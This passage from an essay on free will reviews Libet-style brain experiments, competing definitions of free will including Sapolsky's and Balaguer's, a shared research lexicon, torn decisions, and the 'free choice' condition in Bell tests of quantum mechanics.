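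The researchers trained a computer program to tell the scans that preceded left presses from those that preceded right presses. Two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one towards the back, carried some information about the choice seven seconds before the volunteers reported deciding. Scanners detect changes in blood flow, which lag behind the activity of neurons, so the researchers estimated the true lead at up to ten seconds. People misreading a clock, a common objection to Libet's work, could not explain a gap that long.

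The program's early predictions were right at most about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a follow-up by the same group, people chose whether to add or subtract numbers. Why Evolution Is True's *Yet another experiment showing that conscious "decisions" are made unconsciously* (2013) gives the accuracy there as about 60 percent, four seconds ahead. A newsagent who knows which paper you usually buy can predict your choice far more accurately, and nobody thinks this stops you choosing.

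But the newsagent predicts your choice from preferences you know about. Soon's volunteers knew of no preference, yet their brain activity already favoured one button. This may have been the start of an unconscious decision, or a slight bias that made one button more likely before any decision was made. The researchers did not claim to know which. In a press text carried by Medical Xpress (2008), they warned that their study did not finally rule out free will and said they still had to find out whether people could reverse a decision that these brain regions had prepared.

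### Whether the build-up is a decision

In 2012 Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene questioned whether the readiness potential is a sign of a decision at all. They proposed that activity in the movement areas of the brain drifts up and down all the time, and that a person who has agreed to move "whenever you like" moves when the activity happens to cross a threshold. In a simplified form, their model is:

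*new level = old level + (I − k × old level) × time step + noise*

Here *I* is a weak, steady push that comes from having agreed to move at some point, and *k* is the rate at which activity leaks away. Without noise, the level would settle at *I* divided by *k*, just below the threshold, and the person would never move, so when she moves depends on the noise. The noise is random only in the sense that it is unrelated to any plan to move at that moment. Earlier events could completely determine the noise without contradicting the model.

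The model produces a readiness potential because researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average the activity before it. Every recording ends at the threshold, so the average has to climb towards it. Similarly, if you averaged a river's level over the week before each time it reached a certain mark, you would see a smooth rise, even if nothing at the start of the week had set off a flood. On this account, the start of the build-up does not mark the start of a decision. If the brain commits to moving at a particular moment, it does so when the level crosses the threshold, which is close to when Libet's students said they wanted to move.

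Schurger and colleagues tested this by asking people who were waiting to move to respond as fast as they could to an occasional click. Although nobody could have prepared for the click, a build-up preceded the fastest responses, as we would expect if people respond fastest when their brain activity already happens to be near the threshold. This is good evidence that a build-up can occur without a decision, though it doesn't prove that Libet's students hadn't made one.

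In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues compared choices of different importance. People saw pairs of charities and pressed a button to choose one. In some trials the choice could send $1,000 to the charity they preferred. In others both charities would get the same amount whichever button they pressed. The researchers found the usual readiness potential before the choices that made no difference, but not before the choices that did. If this is right, Libet studied a feature of arbitrary movements that may be missing from the decisions people praise and blame. However, failing to find a faint signal is weaker evidence than finding one, and choosing between charities on a screen is very different from choosing whether to keep a lost wallet.

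Recent work has concentrated on when people become aware of an intention. Libet asked his students to recall this afterwards, and their memories might have depended partly on feeling their hands move. In *Moderate manipulation to somatosensory feedback does not affect Libet-style intentional action*, Shum, Galang and Brass (2025) altered the bodily feedback people got from moving and found no effect, which is mildly reassuring about Libet's method.

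Other researchers interrupt people before they act instead of asking them afterwards. Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) did this in *Probing for intentions* and concluded that the early part of the readiness potential does not reflect awareness of preparing to move. This fits the idea that the early part is only drift. In *Action fluency and conscious intention*, Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026) had people type words they came up with and probed them at unpredictable moments. Across two experiments with 51 participants, conscious intention emerged more than a second before they typed, compared with the fifth of a second before moving that Libet's students reported.

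The gap Libet found therefore depends partly on the task and on how researchers ask. But Huang's result does not show that consciousness comes first. According to the 2026 study *Spatial Distance and Temporal Attentional Focus Modulate Voluntary Action Preparation and Awareness*, the readiness potential can start up to two seconds before a movement.

### One set of results, five definitions

To judge what these experiments show about free will, we have to ask which results would count against it under each definition. The last definition in the table, from the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, requires a neuron whose firing has no prior cause.

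| Definition of free will | What results would have to show to count against it | Whether they do |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as one wills | People move without wanting to, or can't stay still when they want to | No, apart from a few movements that surprised Libet's students |
| Responding to reasons | The process that produces the act would ignore good reasons to act differently | No. The tasks gave people no important reasons to weigh |
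| Conscious initiation of each act | The brain is committed to an act before the person is aware of intending it | Possibly, for wrist movements and arbitrary button presses |
| An undetermined torn decision | Something besides the person's conscious reasons settles which of the tied options she picks | No. Nobody in these experiments was torn in the required sense |
| A neuron whose firing has no prior cause | Earlier events affect the neurons that produce an act | Yes, but we knew this before the experiments |

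The first row has a small exception. In three of Libet's series, students said that a few of their 40 movements had surprised them, because they had not been aware of any urge beforehand. Hume would have to say either that they did not will those movements or that people can will something without noticing. The students wanted to make the other movements and did. Hume's definition does not depend on whether an earlier event in the brain produced the wanting.

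The experiments barely tested Fischer's definition, which requires a process that responds to reasons, but the little evidence they offer suggests that people meet it. Libet and colleagues told their student participants that if they blinked during a trial, they should wait at least one more full turn of the spot before moving. Following that rule requires a process that can respond to reasons.

The experiments seriously threaten free will only under the third definition in the table, and that definition is a poor one. If an act is free only when the person consciously starts it, hardly anything we do is free. A fluent speaker doesn't consciously start each word, and you probably don't decide to turn the key when you get home. We would normally call these acts free because the person is pursuing a goal of their own. Someone who holds the third definition can restrict it to important decisions,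 as Libet's critics recommend, but then can't use wrist movements as evidence that those decisions aren't free.

### Sapolsky's neuron

Sapolsky's book *Determined* (2023) draws on hormones, genes, childhood and culture as well as on experiments like Libet's. In an interview with Crockett (2023), *Everything Is Embedded in What Came Before*, Sapolsky called his definition of free will "totally out in left field" but said he meant it very seriously. His example is a man who has just pulled a trigger, and the four neurons that told his muscles to flex. To show that the man had free will, you would have to show that those neurons would have done exactly the same whatever the neurons around them were doing, and even if he had been less tired, had different hormone levels or genes, or had grown up in another culture.

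Sapolsky's definition of free will requires a person's neurons to be unaffected by anything, including the person's reasons. Nobody's neurons are like that, and nobody would want them to be. Suppose a man is shooting at a target, and his neurons would have fired just the same if a child had run in front of it. He would have come closer to meeting the definition, but most of us would say he had lost control of his hand.

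Critics mostly object that only Sapolsky uses this definition. Balaguer (2025), in *Sapolsky-Freedom and Libertarian-Freedom*, calls it "Sapolsky-freedom" and accepts that we don't have it, but says nobody worth listening to ever thought we did. He adds that if "free will" meant this, you would contradict yourself by saying that your mother influenced a decision but you made it of your own free will. Libertarians such as Kane and Balaguer don't require such a neuron, since they think reasons cause free choices.

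Another neuroscientist, Mitchell (2025), argues in *Undetermined* that freedom from every prior cause is incoherent, because a living thing exists only by carrying forward the effects of its past. In his review of *Determined*, Fischer objects that Sapolsky rules out compatibilism by definition and never argues against it. A forum post, *Robert Sapolsky is simply not talking about compatibilism*, compares the book to a 500-page attack on vegetarianism in which every chapter proves that animals feel pain.

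In *What Does "Free Will" Mean?*, Vonasch, Danielson and Mele (2025) gave 197 Americans five short scenarios in which something outside people's control influenced them. Ninety-two percent agreed that people can choose films of their own free will without complete control over their taste. Eighty-seven percent agreed that people who booked a trip to Hawaii after seeing an advertisement had free will, and 79 percent said the same of people with a gene that makes them slightly more likely to finish college. But in a scenario where scientists used a drug and a brain implant to force an honest man to keep a $20 bill somebody had dropped, 77 percent denied that he had free will.

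This is strong evidence that ordinary speakers don't use Sapolsky's definition. It is much weaker evidence that they are compatibilists, because the gene raised people's chances of graduating by only 5 percent and the advertisement raised bookings by only 3 percent, so the choices could still have been undetermined.

Sapolsky (2025) replied to his critics in *In defense of our lives as biological machines*, arguing that popular intuition is a poor test because it changes with the wording of a question and with the century. By that test, he notes, enslaving some people would have been acceptable in the seventeenth century. He grants Balaguer that someone who wants chocolate ice cream and gets it has Hume's kind of freedom, but he thinks this is the wrong place to look for the freedom by which we judge people's lives. Following Schopenhauer, he says that we can do what we want but can't choose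 what we want, because biology and circumstances we didn't control made us want it.

His point about intuition works against a moral opinion, but not well against a claim about what a phrase means, because its users give it its meaning. For example, most people in the seventeenth century could be wrong about slavery, but they could hardly have been wrong about what they meant by "slave".

The rest of the reply is better because it drops the argument about the neuron and turns to the source definition. Sapolsky now objects that nobody is the origin of his own desires, which is close to what Galen Strawson argued without any neuroscience. Many people take that objection seriously, so it would be unfair to say that only Sapolsky worries about it. But he then needs an argument that people deserve blame only if they chose what they want, and his evidence about hormones and childhoods doesn't supply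 one. Fischer accepts that a person's history can be a reason to blame him less, but he denies that every cause excuses, since we excuse people with epilepsy because of the *kind* of cause at work.

Sapolsky also writes that the future was not already determined after the Big Bang, because the universe is too chaotic to predict. But in 2023 he told Crockett, correctly, that it is a "fatal flaw" to conclude that something is not determined because it is unpredictable. This inconsistency doesn't much affect his argument about desires, which applies whether or not determinism is true.

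### A lexicon for fifty researchers

Scientists and philosophers have tried to avoid this kind of quarrel by agreeing on definitions before running experiments. The philosopher Alfred Mele launched the Big Questions in Free Will project in 2010. According to Mele's essay *Free Will* (2023), the John Templeton Foundation gave it $4.4 million, and about fifty scientists, philosophers and theologians took part over four years. Its organizers expected applicants for certain grants to use key terms as defined in a shared lexicon. Mele and another philosopher, Timothy O'Connor, wrote the lexicon with the scientists Patrick Haggard and Kathleen Vohs.

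*Free Will Lexicon*, by Haggard, Mele and colleagues, defines free will as the ability to act freely and gives two accounts of free action. On the compatibilist account, a sane person acts freely if she acts intentionally after informed, rational deliberation, without compulsion or coercion. On the incompatibilist account, the past and the laws of nature must also leave her more than one option, at least in the clearest cases. The lexicon doesn't choose between the two accounts. It also lists four senses of "control" and three of "consciousness", and tells applicants who want to use the word "will" to state clearly what they mean by it.

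So the project met the demand for clarity without settling what free will is, which is useful for interpreting Libet's experiment. Libet called his students' movements "freely voluntary", mainly because nothing external prompted them and the students could choose when to move. The lexicon lists roughly this as one sense of "voluntary action", which it distinguishes from free action. By its compatibilist account, the wrist movements aren't clear examples of free action, because the students didn't deliberate about them. This doesn't make them unfree, since the account gives only a sufficient condition for free action.

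The lexicon also distinguishes the general readiness potential from a later part that is stronger on one side of the brain and reflects a choice of hand. The general build-up involves no choice between left and right, so this distinction is a reason not to treat Libet's result as a finding about which of two things somebody will do.

Definitions that experts agree on can still include a theory that turns out to be wrong. The lexicon says that readiness potentials reflect the developing preparation of an action. If Schurger is right, much of the build-up is drift, but a researcher who took the lexicon's wording as a definition would have trouble stating that hypothesis. This entry is easy to repair, because people can point to the curve on a recording and argue about what produces it.

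### Torn decisions as an open question

Balaguer thinks the most interesting question about human freedom is one for scientists. He has argued that people control their torn decisions if those decisions are undetermined in the right way, so scientists still have to find out whether any of them are. In his view, nobody has a good reason to believe either answer.

Balaguer replies to Libet that even if the readiness potential is an unconscious preparation for a torn decision, it may cause a person to make *some* decision now, or cause the choice to come from among the options that seem equally good, without affecting *which* of them she picks. Libet's students had only one movement to make, so their recordings can't show that it affects which option a person picks.

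The button presses are harder for Balaguer to explain, because if brain activity a few seconds earlier makes the left button more likely, the choice is not wholly undetermined in his sense. But choosing between the left and right buttons is not a torn decision. Campbell explains that Balaguer separates torn decisions from cases like that of the donkey between two identical piles of hay. The donkey has the same reasons for choosing either pile, so it has nothing to feel torn about.

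Sapolsky thinks a true torn decision can never occur. He argues that scientists keep finding hidden biological causes for things people once blamed on bad mothers or laziness, such as schizophrenia and dyslexia. Balaguer agrees that many decisions that *feel* torn probably have hidden causes, but he needs only some that don't. Sapolsky's examples concern what makes someone likely to develop a condition, not what makes her accept a particular job offer. They do make it seem unlikely that a person's mood, her last meal and the order in which she heard the options never tip the balance even slightly. Balaguer allows for decisions that outside factors influence but don't settle, and says that people have a partial version of the freedom he describes when they make them. Such decisions seem more likely to exist than wholly undetermined ones.

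Sapolsky and Balaguer also disagree about whether tiny undetermined events could matter in something as large as a brain. Sapolsky thinks they would cancel out. Balaguer replies that this can't be true of everything large, because a laboratory instrument can turn one undetermined event in an atom into a visible reading. He is right, but physicists design such instruments to amplify tiny events, and nobody has shown that a brain amplifies them when someone feels torn. Balaguer can still point out that neuroscientists already use probabilities to describe parts of the brain. For instance, a signal that reaches the end of a nerve cell doesn't always make the cell release its chemical messenger. Neuroscientists don't know whether such failures are undetermined or have causes too small for them to follow.

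An experiment on this question would have to use real torn decisions. Suppose volunteers made 400 choices between options they had rated as equally good for different reasons, and a program tried to predict each choice from a recording made just beforehand. By guessing, it would be right about 200 times, give or take 10. If it were right all 400 times, the choices would almost certainly be determined. If it were right 240 times, matching the 60 percent accuracy in the button experiments, then either something was influencing the choices or the volunteers weren't as torn as they said.

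If the program were right 200 times, its failure would be harder to interpret. Perhaps nothing in the brain settles the choice beforehand, or perhaps something does and the scanner missed it. Failure is more probable if the choices are undetermined, so it would slightly raise the odds that they are undetermined. Failure with a much better scanner would raise those odds more. Perfect prediction could lower them far more sharply than any run of failures could raise them.

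There are two practical problems. Balaguer thinks people make only a few torn decisions a day, so at three a day, making 400 in ordinary life would take more than four months. Decisions also have no sharp beginning, as Balaguer accepts. If the program succeeds with a recording made a tenth of a second early, Sapolsky can say it detected the cause of the decision, and Balaguer can say it detected the first part of the decision.

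Even a perfect recording of brain activity might not show whether a torn decision was determined. If scientists traced the decision to the opening of a few channels in the wall of a nerve cell, they would still have to ask whether anything determined that the channels would open. Balaguer leaves this question to physicists, who have deterministic and indeterministic interpretations of quantum mechanics and no solid evidence for any of them. Experimenters can test the rival theories that predict slightly different results. But David Bohm's deterministic theory is designed to give the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics, so no ordinary experiment would favour one over the other. Balaguer is right that this is an open question about the world, but it may stay open.

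### "Free choice" in physics

Physicists use "free choice" in a different sense in Bell tests, experiments named after John Bell, who proposed the idea in 1964. A source sends pairs of photons, or particles of light, one to each of two distant detectors. Each detector has two settings, and each measurement gives either +1 or −1.

Suppose that every photon carries its answers with it from the start, and that neither detector affects the other. Call the answers at the first detector A and A′, one for each setting, and those at the second detector B and B′. For every pair, consider

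*S = A × (B + B′) + A′ × (B − B′)*

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. S is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't be more than 2. Quantum mechanics predicts an average of up to about 2.83, and experiments agree with quantum mechanics.

Nobody can measure all four answers on one pair, because each detector has only one setting at a time. Physicists measure the four combinations on different pairs and put the averages together. This works only if the pairs that meet one combination of settings are like the pairs that meet the others. If λ stands for the hidden state of a pair, and *a* and *b* for the settings, the condition is

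*p(λ | a, b) = p(λ)*

In other words, you can't learn anything about the hidden states from the settings. Physicists call this condition "free choice" or "measurement independence". A student who has learned only half the syllabus will get full marks if all the exam questions happen to come from that half, but her marks wouldn't show that she knows the rest. Similarly, photons with ordinary hidden answers could exceed the limit of 2 if those answers were matched to the settings in the right way.

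Dominik Rauch, Anton Zeilinger and colleagues limited this possibility in 2018. They used two telescopes on La Palma to collect light from distant quasars, which are extremely bright centres of galaxies, and let the colour of that light choose the settings. The measured value exceeded Bell's limit by more than nine standard deviations. The light from the nearer quasar had left it about 7.8 billion years earlier, so if some common cause had matched the photons to the settings, it must have acted before then, unless something had altered the light on its way. The researchers calculated that this ruled out 96 percent of the region of space and time where such a cause could have been. A cause near the beginning of the universe could still have matched the photons to the settings.

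Nobody's decision set the detectors in this experiment. The condition is statistical, and a rolled die can meet it. It can also hold when a person's choice of settings is determined, as long as whatever determined it has no connection with the photons. If the condition failed, a physicist who turned the dial herself could still be doing what she wanted, for good reasons. So Ines and Paul can't learn from the quasars whether Tom controlled what he did with the wallet. The result doesn't show that determinism is false either, since Bohm's theory is deterministic and also predicts results beyond Bell's limit, because it lets distant particles affect each other instantly.

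Other physicists did use human choices. In November 2016, about 100,000 volunteers tapped out zeros and ones in an online game, and laboratories on several continents used the digits to set their equipment. The physicists needed the taps to be unrelated to the particles, and for that purpose it did not matter whether the volunteers had free will.
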